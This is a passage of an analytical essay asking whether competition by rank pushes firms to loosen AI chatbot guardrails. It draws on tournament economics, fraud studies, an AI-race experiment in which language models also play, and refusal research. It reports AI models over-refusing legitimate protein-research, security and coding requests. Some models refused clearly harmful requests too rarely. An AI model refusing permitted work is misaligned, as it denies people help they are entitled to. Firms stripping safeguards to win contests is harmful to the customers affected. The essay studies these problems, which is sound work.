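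Risk can also widen the pay gap, rather than result from it. A volatile company may have to pay more to attract a chief executive, and stock options in it are worth more because its share price swings further. Some chief executives may have talked a friendly board into a large salary, a concern that Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried have raised about executive pay in general. A wide gap in these cases doesn't show that the managers below the chief executive are competing harder.

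Chief executives in one industry compare themselves with nearly the same top salary in any given year, so the one with the largest industry gap is the one with the lowest pay. That person has the most to gain from moving, but perhaps also the smallest chance of an offer. Coles, Li and Wang tried to deal with such problems by using instrumental variables, which isolate the changes in the gap that come from some outside factor, on the assumption that this factor affects performance only through the gap. The result is reliable only if that assumption holds, and an effect of 0.34 is so large that the gap may still reflect other things that successful companies have in common.

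Decisions about research budgets and debt are also very different from decisions about a chatbot's settings. Boards review research spending and borrowing, and the money at risk belongs mostly to shareholders and lenders. The person who chooses how strict a content filter should be is probably far below the chief executive and may have no chance of getting the top job. The studies support the claim that larger prizes accompany more risk-taking, but they don't show how far down the company the effect extends.

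### An AI race in the laboratory

An experiment avoids the pay-gap problem because the researcher sets the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after each one from then on. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

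Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out their entire earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, their expected earnings are about 61 units each with the 10% cap, 27 with the 60% cap and 7 with the 90% cap.

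A little unsafe development is far more tempting than a lot. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe in just one of nine rounds wins the whole prize, because any lead is enough, even half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10%, even with the highest cap.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, and the data supported none of the main ones. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, but the rates were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively. They also expected people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such relation.

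The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. The Unsafe rate in that group was 64.0%, significantly higher than in the other two. But the group also differed in other ways. About 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the groups with the 60% and 90% caps. In the main regressions, which adjust for nationality, age and sex, the cap had no statistically significant effect.

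The researchers found the result in the title through exploratory analysis, looking for patterns after their planned tests had failed. The main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that people reacted to their rival's choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

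The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely significant in the full specification, which adjusts for the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again, perhaps because people who like the Unsafe option choose it often and get ahead as a result.

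The experiment's main limitation for the argument about guardrails is that everyone had a rival and competed for the same prize. Without a group that raced alone, the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank on Unsafe behaviour from the effect of the higher pay in each round. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not cover harm to third parties. Still, players tended to copy their rivals, which suggests that if one agency loosens its chatbot, the other may follow even if it would not have wanted to go first.

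In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. People's strategies varied widely, while most models used a narrow range.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, in which the effect of rank depended on the model and its instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when it led and 33.1% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63.2% of the time and players in last place 50.2%. Pham and colleagues think this may be because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders are often those who were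 already taking risks. Rank made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

The instruction mattered far more. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well such models follow the game. In one check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and they are a poor guide to how companies behave. The findings may become more relevant if companies start letting AI agents choose their products' settings, since an agent's instructions could then matter more than the company's rank.

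### What kind of risk a looser model adds

The tournament models above mostly treat risk as symmetric. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) instead lets contestants choose any distribution of performance with a fixed average and no values below zero. When many contestants compete for a single prize, they choose a distribution with many poor results and a few excellent ones. When everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize, they choose one with mostly good results and an occasional very bad one.

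In a laboratory experiment, Fang and colleagues let participants build their own distributions, and the shapes shifted largely as predicted. A firm competing by rank therefore cares about where the extra risk lies as well as how much there is. When only one firm can win, a firm that is behind needs some chance of a result good enough to overtake the leader.

Loosening a guardrail may not give a trailing company a chance to catch up. If a travel chatbot's refusals turn away 4% of enquiries, removing them all gains the agency at most 4 percentage points, and an agency that trails by 10 points will still be behind. The possible harm has no such limit. An invented refund policy could cost a traveller thousands and come to the attention of the employer's travel manager the same afternoon.

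Suppose a looser setting brought no gain and a 5% chance of a disaster that loses the contest. If an agency was level with its rival, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 47.5%. No ambitious agency would choose that setting, however far behind it was, because it widens the range of outcomes only by adding worse ones.

Suppose the looser setting adds 2 points to the agency's score in 19 months out of 20 and lowers it by 40 in the other. The average score falls slightly, but with luck as in the first worked example, the agency's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%, because in a contest by rank a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. An agency paid for each enquiry it settled would reject the same setting.

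Loosening guardrails can therefore help a firm win a tournament, but not for the same reason that a laggard gambles. It appeals most to a firm in a close contest, where 2 points might decide the result. Some products may also have a real chance of an exceptional result, such as a security tool that finds a high-profile flaw once its model stops refusing to look. Nobody seems to have measured how loosening guardrails changes the full range of a product's results, so its effect on risk is still a guess for most uses.

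A traveller who gets a wrong answer about refunds may not discover it until weeks after the trial ends. By then, the employer will have seen only the extra settled enquiries, and the agency will already have the account. An agency that knows this and chooses the looser setting is closer to cutting corners than to gambling.

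## Cutting corners to win

A travel agency that switches to an untried chatbot is gambling, because it may end up settling fewer enquiries than before. An agency that lets its present chatbot answer legal questions it ought to pass to a human is cutting a corner. It will almost certainly settle more enquiries, and its main worry is that the employer might read the transcripts. Corner-cutting carries a risk of detection, but it raises a firm's expected performance, at least as the judge measures it. It can therefore appeal to firms that do not want to gamble, including those slightly ahead.

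### When cheating pays

Suppose a contestant in Lazear and Rosen's model can add an amount a to its output by cheating. Someone detects this with probability p, and the cheat then pays a penalty F. As before, W is the prize gap and G gives the chance of winning for a given lead in effort. Cheating pays if

W × [G(e_j − e_k + a) − G(e_j − e_k)] > p × F

Cutting corners is worthwhile only if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the prize gap, exceeds the expected penalty. This condition applies Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime to a contest. In that theory, people offend when they expect to gain more than they lose.

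In the first worked example, the prize gap was 100 and each contestant's luck had a standard deviation of 10. If an agency is level with an honest rival, a shortcut that adds 5 points raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 64%, a gain worth about 14 on average. If the employer catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must be about 140, more than the prize gap, to deter the agency.

The conditions that make contestants work harder also make cheating more tempting. Doubling the prize gap doubles the value of the shortcut, and doubling the standard deviation of luck cuts the added chance of winning to 7 percentage points. An employer who offers a bigger prize to get more effort therefore needs heavier penalties or more frequent checks to keep cheating from increasing.

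Taking the prize back from a dishonest winner is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who loses has nothing to return. In the example, an agency facing an honest rival would still gain by cheating unless the employer caught more than about 22% of cheats.

Whether an agency cheats also depends on whether it expects its rival to cheat. Suppose the employer catches a quarter of cheats, and nobody gets the account if the winner is caught. If the rival is honest, cheating lowers an agency's chance of getting the account from 50% to 48%, so the agency stays honest. If the rival cheats, cheating raises the agency's chance from 36% to 37.5%, so it cheats too.

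*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* analyses this problem, in which the benefit of cheating depends on what others do and more than one outcome can be stable. One remedy it considers is to give the prize to whoever performed best without cheating. In the example, this fully deters cheating. An honest agency facing a cheat would win the account 52% of the time, but only 47% if it cheated too.

*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* shows that the leader has more incentive to cheat than the laggard when audits are unlikely, and less when they are likely. The worked example suggests why. If one agency leads by 10 points, the 5-point shortcut adds about 12 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning when the laggard cheats, but only about 10 when the laggard is honest. The same shortcut adds about 12 points to the laggard's chance when the leader is honest,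 and about 10 when the leader cheats. So if audits are rare enough that both cheat, the leader has more to lose by stopping. If they are common enough that neither cheats, the laggard has more to gain by starting. The paper also finds that an organiser can deter cheating more efficiently by basing audits on contestants' starting positions or final ranks than by checking everyone equally often.

A penalty may also miss the person who made the decision. Wu (2019) studies contests in which a manager benefits from a contestant's cheating and can influence it, but only the contestant faces punishment. A coach and an athlete can be in this position, or a manager and an engineer.

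### Fraud and the contest for the top job

Vice-presidents who want to be chief executive have a reason to make their results look better than they are. Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015), in *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud*, tested whether fraud is more common where the prize is larger, measuring the prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and the median vice-president's. Vice-presidents could plausibly be involved in fraud, since earlier research cited in the paper identified 1,433 executives responsible for corporate frauds, and only 515 of them were chief executives.

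The main sample contains 111 US companies that faced credible shareholder lawsuits over fraud beginning between 1994 and 2004, and 2,309 companies that did not. In the year before the alleged fraud began, the typical pay gap was $3.29 million at the sued companies and $1.21 million at the others. Much of that difference reflects size, because larger companies pay their chief executives more. At companies that were not sued but were matched to the sued ones by size, industry and year, the typical gap was $2.21 million.

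After adjusting for size, growth, financing needs and other factors, Haß and colleagues estimated that doubling the gap from $1.2 million to $2.4 million raises the yearly probability of fraud from 0.38% to 0.52%. The increase from a doubling may be closer to 0.10 percentage points than 0.14, because they measure the gap in logarithms and appear to treat an increase of one log unit, which is a 2.7-fold rise, as a doubling. Fraud is rare in either case, but the relative increase is substantial.

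The relation held in many of their checks but not all. In the matched sample, it was no longer significant (p = 0.13) once they added measures of how far executives' wealth depended on the share price and its volatility. It also lost significance there when they added measures of corporate governance, which left only 68 fraud companies in the sample. They warn against a causal interpretation because something they could not observe, such as company culture, may affect both pay and fraud.

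*Buying Bad Behavior* (Shi, Connelly and Sanders, 2016) found that the pay gap between the chief executive and other top managers also predicts securities class actions, which are joint lawsuits by investors. The gap predicts these lawsuits especially well at companies that run many unrelated businesses, where managers depend less on one another, and at companies that face little outside uncertainty. The second result fits the condition for cheating, since a shortcut is less likely to change who wins when luck plays a large part.

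But a lawsuit is only an allegation, and investors usually sue after the share price has fallen sharply. Kini and Williams found that companies with larger pay gaps are riskier, so they may have more sharp falls, and therefore more lawsuits, even if they cheat no more than other companies.

A wide pay gap could also lead to more fraud being reported. *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems* (Lazarus, 2025) describes research in which large gaps between chief executives' and employees' pay made employees more willing to inform on their companies. Haß and colleagues partly deal with this by using the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have misstated them, whether or not anyone has caught it. Companies with larger pay gaps had higher scores.

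### A penny above the forecast

Chief executives have already won the contest inside their own company, but may still want a better-paid post elsewhere. Huang, Jiang and Xie (2023), in *The Dark Side of Industry Tournament Incentives*, studied whether this leads them to manipulate their company's earnings. They measured the prize by the same industry pay gap as Coles, Li and Wang. The median gap was $14.4 million, and median chief executive pay was about $3.1 million.

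They looked for companies whose quarterly earnings exactly matched analysts' average forecast or beat it by no more than one cent a share. Harder work should help a company beat forecasts by all sorts of margins, so an excess of results at or just above the forecast suggests that someone adjusted the figures. Such results made up about 13.2% of the 81,947 company-quarters. They were 1.7 percentage points more likely when the pay gap was one standard deviation wider (on a log scale, as in all their estimates). The gap had no significant effect on beating the forecast by more than a cent.

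A gap one standard deviation wider also raised the probability of accounting irregularities that later led to a restatement by 1 percentage point, from a base of 2.2%. Companies with wider gaps published fewer negative announcements and more positive ones, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted for how well the companies were doing.

Evidence that they changed how they ran the business was weaker. For example, a company can raise this quarter's earnings by cutting advertising, much as it could by dropping a safeguard. Of three measures of such behaviour, only unusually low discretionary spending was significantly related to the pay gap.

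Huang and colleagues tried harder than Haß and colleagues to establish cause. They compared the same chief executive at the same company across different years. They also used two instrumental variables, the average pay of nearby chief executives in other industries and the total pay of all chief executives in the same industry.

The finding depends heavily on these instruments, because ordinary regressions showed no significant relation. Huang and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for this. Chief executives who just beat forecasts receive raises, which narrow the gap, so those who manipulate earnings can look as if they had less to gain. But total pay in an industry probably rises during a boom, and a boom might encourage manipulation for other reasons, such as investors' high expectations. If so, the second instrument would give a misleading result.

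A further test compared US states by whether their courts accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a company stop a departing executive from joining a rival on the grounds that the executive would inevitably use its trade secrets. The relation between the pay gap and manipulation was significant only in states without the doctrine. It was also significant only for chief executives under 63, who are less likely to be about to retire. A significant result in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, but the pattern is what one would expect if the prize motivates only executives who can win it.

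The prize seems to exist, since chief executives who met or narrowly beat forecasts more often received higher pay the following year. They were also more likely to move to a better-paid post in the same industry, although Huang and colleagues studied only 25 such moves.

### Companies that are behind at half-time

All three studies use a pay gap as the prize, which has the measurement problems already described. Guo (2026), in *Essays on Corporate Misconduct*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, instead uses contracts that explicitly pay chief executives by rank. Each contract compares the company's share return with that of named peers over three years. In Microsoft's 2024 contract, finishing at or below the 20th percentile multiplied the payout by 0.75, and finishing at or above the 80th multiplied it by as much as 1.5.

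Guo examined 2,613 such awards at 126 large US companies between 2000 and 2021. Guo classed a company as losing if its share return was below its peers' median halfway through the contract, and measured the change in recorded violations from the first 18 months to the second. The violations database covers offences against employees, customers, competitors, the environment and the government, so it is a closer proxy for dropped safeguards than company accounts are.

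The change in the total number of violations did not differ significantly between losing and winning companies. But the number with penalties above $500,000 rose by 0.397 more at losing companies, or about two extra severe violations for every five awards. Guo interprets this as a strategy in which executives who want to catch up choose the violations that bring the largest gains. That could be right, since a chief executive probably has little to do with a $6,000 fine at one warehouse. But when Guo plots the estimate at different penalty thresholds, it rises steeply above $500,000, so the result may depend partly on the threshold chosen.

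Guo's estimate that losing companies' penalties were about five times higher deserves less weight. It comes from the logarithm of one plus the penalty in dollars. Because many companies had no penalties in a given period, the multiple would change if the calculation used thousands of dollars instead.

The more detailed results match the condition for cheating quite well. The effect was stronger when the award was large relative to the chief executive's pay the previous year, meaning a bigger prize. It was also stronger when the chief executive chaired the board or more of the directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure, either of which may reduce the expected penalty.

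The effect was also stronger for companies slightly behind their peers than for those far behind. This is the clearest difference between corner-cutting and gambling. In the worked example, a 5-point shortcut adds about 12 percentage points to the chance of winning for a contestant who is 10 points behind, but less than half a percentage point for one who is 40 points behind and needs a gamble instead.

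The main weakness is timing. Regulators may record a violation long after it happens, so, as Guo acknowledges, some violations recorded in the second half of a contract probably happened in the first. A violation could then be the cause of a company's low rank instead of the result. For example, a serious accident in the first year might lower the company's share price, even if the fine doesn't arrive until the third. The result holds when Guo adjusts for the company's own share return, which helps, but investors' suspicions could still have affected its rank.

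The contracts also overlap, with about 21 awards per company, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than the total. The result held when Guo excluded the overlapping contracts.

Recorded violations also depend on people's willingness to report them. Another chapter of the thesis finds that recorded wage theft (paying workers less than the law requires) rose after US states passed laws protecting employees who discuss their pay. Guo thinks this is probably because more workers spoke up.

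### Crashes and injuries

Motor racing is a good place to test whether prizes encourage people to neglect safety. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car circuit. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of everyone else. A larger gap improved drivers' performance, but once the gap was above average, increasing it further hardly helped.

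To measure danger, the researchers counted caution laps, which drivers run slowly and without overtaking while crews clear debris from the track. Across all races, the prize gap had almost no relation to the number of these laps. They found a relation only when they allowed it to differ at very high prizes. Beyond one standard deviation above the mean, each extra $1,000 added about 4.5 caution laps, or more than 10% of the average. Below that level, each extra $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer laps, as though drivers were taking more care.

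The first of these estimates rests on very few races, since all but three had prize gaps between about $8,000 and $13,000. Becker and Huselid left out Daytona, the richest race, and both effects became much weaker when they put it back. Drivers also face an immediate penalty that most firms do not, because a driver who crashes may be hurt and will probably lose the race. A travel agency that gives wrong advice in the second week of a trial, for example, can still win the account. A larger prize therefore also gives drivers a reason to avoid crashing.

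In *The effect of within-firm vertical pay disparity in occupational safety*, Ramírez, Tarziján and Singer (2022) studied a much larger sample of more than 110,000 Chilean companies. They treated pay disparity between a company's levels as a sign that the company rewards relative performance. Where disparity was one standard deviation higher, workers in the lower-paid half had about 10% more injuries and lost almost 19% more days of work, so the average injury seems to have kept them off work about 8% longer. The relation was weaker in state-owned companies and in those with more female employees.

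Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers in such companies push themselves harder and accept more danger. That would differ from managers removing a safeguard, because the people taking the risk are also the ones who get hurt. But a company with dangerous manual jobs and highly paid engineers would also have high pay disparity and many injuries, even if nobody there was competing for promotion. The figures show only an association, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

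Safety can also suffer when there is no contest. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at US companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. This isn't a contest, because every company can meet its own forecast. The companies that met or just beat their forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which suggests that managers were cutting costs to meet them.

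Executives' stock options can have a similar effect. HR Grapevine (2025) describes research, presented by Monika Tarsalewska, on chief executives whose wealth rises more when the share price becomes more volatile. Their companies had more violations of safety and labour law. Tarsalewska says safety and compliance improved after a regulatory change made options less prominent in executive pay. Guo also found that wage theft rose after states adopted rules that made it easier for shareholders to remove directors. Both findings rely on a change in the rules, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but neither involves competition by rank.

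These comparisons are a problem for the argument that competition by rank makes firms loosen guardrails more than they would anyway. Testing that argument would mean comparing firms paid by rank with firms that have equally strong rewards for their own results. The studies of fraud and earnings adjust for some of executives' other incentives, but none makes this comparison directly. Their results might show only that people cut more corners when more money is at stake.

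Football leagues changed the prize more cleanly when they raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the effects. As Haß and colleagues recount, teams put in more effort but also did more to hinder their opponents, with more defenders and more bookings. Theory also predicts that leaders will tend to sabotage rivals and that teams that are behind will tend to take more risk, but *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found neither tendency in another natural experiment with professional teams.

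### From accounts to filters

The studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Haß and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use pay gaps and shareholder lawsuits, and most of the corporate evidence comes from large US companies. Haß and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and Guo all try to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of the kind of company that holds it, but each attempt has a weak point. Large prizes probably encourage some corner-cutting, especially among people with a realistic chance of winning and little supervision, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

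Loosening an AI model's filter is closer to removing a machine guard to speed up a factory line than to manipulating a company's accounts. Removing the guard increases output but also creates a real danger, while manipulating accounts only makes the company look better. A travel agency that loosens its chatbot's filter does settle more enquiries, and most of its customers are better off.

The expected penalty for accounting fraud is also very different from that for choosing a looser filter. Fraud can lead to prison, and companies accused of it have lost as much as 38% of their market value, according to research that Haß and colleagues cite. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that at most a third of frauds are detected, so even severe punishments are far from certain. A firm that chooses a looser filter from its provider's menu may not be breaking any rule. In the worked example, a setting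 that added 2 points to an agency's score would be worth about 5.6, and the agency would choose it unless it expected to lose at least that much from complaints, legal claims or a ruined reputation.

This could make loosening a filter much more common than fraud, even if each case does far less damage. It also means that many people who do it won't think they are cheating. Some will be right, because they are only removing unnecessary refusals, but others will be skipping a safeguard because their provider lets them. Competition can weaken safeguards this way even without a formal ranking, as when vehicle-testing stations pass polluting cars to keep their customers.

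A filter leaves better evidence than most shortcuts. The firm's settings are on record, and a customer can put the same question to two chatbots and compare the answers. An employer that looked for a filter during the trial would have a good chance of finding it. But the employer would have to know which questions to ask, and it would have no reason to suspect a filter from the monthly count of settled enquiries.

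The person who changes the setting may not be competing for any prize. The violations Guo counted happened at individual facilities, where most staff don't share in the chief executive's bonus. If the bonus did cause the violations, the pressure must have reached staff through budgets and targets. The researcher Aneesh Raghunandan, whom Guo quotes on wage theft, doubts that companies set out to steal. He says managers ask for lower costs and "look the other way if you cut some corners". At the travel agency, a manager could set a target for settled enquiries and never ask how the chatbot met it.

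## What guardrails cost a competing firm

A target for settled enquiries gives a firm reason to loosen its chatbot's guardrails only if they make the target harder to meet. They may do so because the model refuses harmless requests, or because the training that taught it to refuse made it worse at other tasks. Filters also take time and money to run, and some guardrails rule out a whole line of business.

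When firms compete by rank, a guardrail hurts a firm only where a rival's product does better without it. If both travel agencies use the same model at the same settings, the model refuses the same kinds of question at both, and the loss largely cancels out of the ranking, as losses from an airline strike would. Most of the research measures the absolute loss from a guardrail, which may overstate the loss in rank.

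### How people judge a refusal

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was about 88% accurate when tested. It separates ethical refusals, in which the model declines on grounds such as safety or legality, from technical ones, in which the model lacks something it needs, such as live data.

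Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. After adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

An ethical refusal greatly reduced a model's chance of winning, but such refusals made up only 2.7% of all answers, so they lowered the average model's overall win rate by about 1 percentage point. A model that refused three times as often would lose about 3 points, which could change the result only in a close contest.

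A refusal does the most damage when the competing product answers. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Their overall win rate is higher because some faced another refusal or a hedged answer.

The penalty shrinks when the request is plainly harmful. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content that appears to break the company's rules. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. When the tool flagged a request as illicit, the refusal won 15% of comparisons and tied another 51%, so voters liked it at least as much as the alternative about two-thirds of the time.

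Wording also helps. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 points more often than other ethical refusals, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested an alternative. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task received a penalty of only about 7 points, a fifth of the penalty for refusing. The travel chatbot might therefore lose little by saying that it can't give legal advice and then listing the airline's published cancellation terms.

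These votes predate 2025, and models have changed a great deal since, though the way they refuse may have changed less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines 3,200 answers and finds that most models still justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

AI judges penalize ethical refusals less than people do. When GPT-4o judges the Chatbot Arena comparisons, ethical refusals win 31% of the time. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o declares fewer ties, but the adjusted estimates also show a smaller penalty. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 12 points when GPT-4o is the judge, 23 points when Llama 3 70B is, and 32 points when people vote (with slightly different adjustments from those above). If the employer in the travel trial had an AI model grade the transcripts, a strict chatbot might do better than if the employer's own staff graded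 them.

Votes don't show which parts of a refusal people dislike. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 480 participants in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings. Participants read a request and an innocent or malicious motive for making it, then rated a prepared answer. The answer was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer or a full one.

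Flat refusals did worst on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers, which give general information but nothing specific enough to act on, had less than half the negative effect. Participants still liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a guardrail works.

Partial answers are also less useful to a firm than the ratings suggest. Zheng and colleagues define them as deliberately vague answers without an explicit refusal. A traveller who receives a friendly paragraph about refunds in general may leave a good rating, then ring the agency an hour later because the enquiry is still unsettled. Participants also judged single answers in an imagined situation, and nobody depended on the result.

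### Legitimate work that models turn away

The average refusal rate on a public chat site is of little use to a firm whose whole business involves requests close to what guardrails block. Refusal rates in such fields can be much higher, and they differ greatly between models.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein research in May 2026. The requests came in groups of three, with much the same task applied to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the more cautious estimate ranges from 6 to 78 times.

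A biotechnology firm using one of the strictest models could therefore be at a disadvantage against a rival using a permissive one. The disadvantage is greatest when the model runs a chain of tasks without supervision, because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step stops the whole process. If a job has 20 steps and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, about 18% of jobs will fail.

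Low refusal rates have a drawback too. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, five times each. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once in 75 attempts. A firm that chose one of these models to avoid interruptions would have to build its own safeguards or go without them. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they have run into refusals themselves. Their test counts refusals but does not measure lost money or research time.

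Computer security has the same difficulty, since defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests to AI models from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests served a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

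Words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", made refusals more likely. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing such words, compared with 11.2% of the others. Stating that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. People may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, but a follow-up test suggests that mentioning it accounted for part of the difference.

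Campbell and colleagues tested three models from 2024. The strictest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 19.5% of requests, and the most permissive, Llama 3.3 70B, refused 6.6%. These figures are higher than a count of flat refusals would be, because they include vague or watered-down help.

More recent complaints suggest that the problem persists. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, describes how security professionals reacted to the public release of Claude Fable. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security group, said the model refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards, as if good programming practice were a security operation. Another researcher said that code review could trigger them too.

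These people know the work well, and their examples show over-refusal that helps nobody. But they spoke in the first days after a release, when people whose requests went through had less reason to post. None of them said how much time they had lost or whether their employer had switched to another model. Suiche also thought it reasonable for Anthropic to start strict and relax the limits later.

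### Capability lost in training

Safety training can also weaken a model on tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards. If the score has fallen, the tax is

J(θ₀) − J(θ)

If the score is the same or higher, there is no tax.

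Safety training can make a model much less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their reasoning accuracy by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Training on a different set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but left the models less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The remedies it reviews reduced the loss, though a slight one remained.

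Later work suggests that much of the damage comes from the training examples, not from safety itself. Developers often take these examples from another model or from human writers, whose reasoning differs from that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites the examples to resemble the model's own output. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the same kind of refusal data, while the model stayed about as safe. *SAVeR²* instead chooses examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can check.

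A downstream firm rarely faces this tax directly. The tax is the capability a model loses relative to the version before safety training, which the provider doesn't normally sell. The agency can only compare finished products, and the one with more safety training may still be the most capable. If both agencies rent the same model, they both have the same loss. The tax matters more to a firm that trains an open-weight model to refuse more requests, because its product could be weaker than one from a rival that used the same model unchanged.

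### Filters, delays and handovers

Filters leave the model's abilities intact, but each message needs a further check, which uses computing power. If the filter judges only complete answers, the customer has to wait until the model has finished writing and the filter has checked the answer. The wait is probably too short to matter for a travel chatbot. It could matter more in a voice service, where customers notice pauses, or in a long automated job with hundreds of checks.

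The larger expense probably comes after a filter stops something. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 enquiries during the trial and its filters send 4% of them to staff. At $6 each, those 400 enquiries cost $2,400, which is probably a small sum for an agency competing for a large account. But the employer counts only enquiries settled without human help, so all 400 lower the agency's score.

Claude Fable's safeguards can switch a conversation to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the June launch, according to cnBeta. The loss is then the difference in quality between the two models, which may be negligible for a simple question but decisive for a hard one. There is little evidence on this loss because tests that count refusals miss answers that are only slower or worse.

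### Customers a firm cannot serve

A firm can apologise for a refusal and send the customer to a member of staff, but not if its provider forbids the service altogether. El and Zou (2025) report such a limit in *Moloch's Bargain*. They tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini further on election material, and OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable block on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. A company that writes campaign messages would therefore have needed another model for such training, while an advertising agency would not.

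A limit of this kind creates an opening for competitors with weaker technology. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They estimated a discrete choice model, which uses people's choices to measure how much they value each feature of a product and to predict what they would choose if the features changed. Here, people decide whether to make a safe or a risky request and which language model would answer it best, given that it might refuse.

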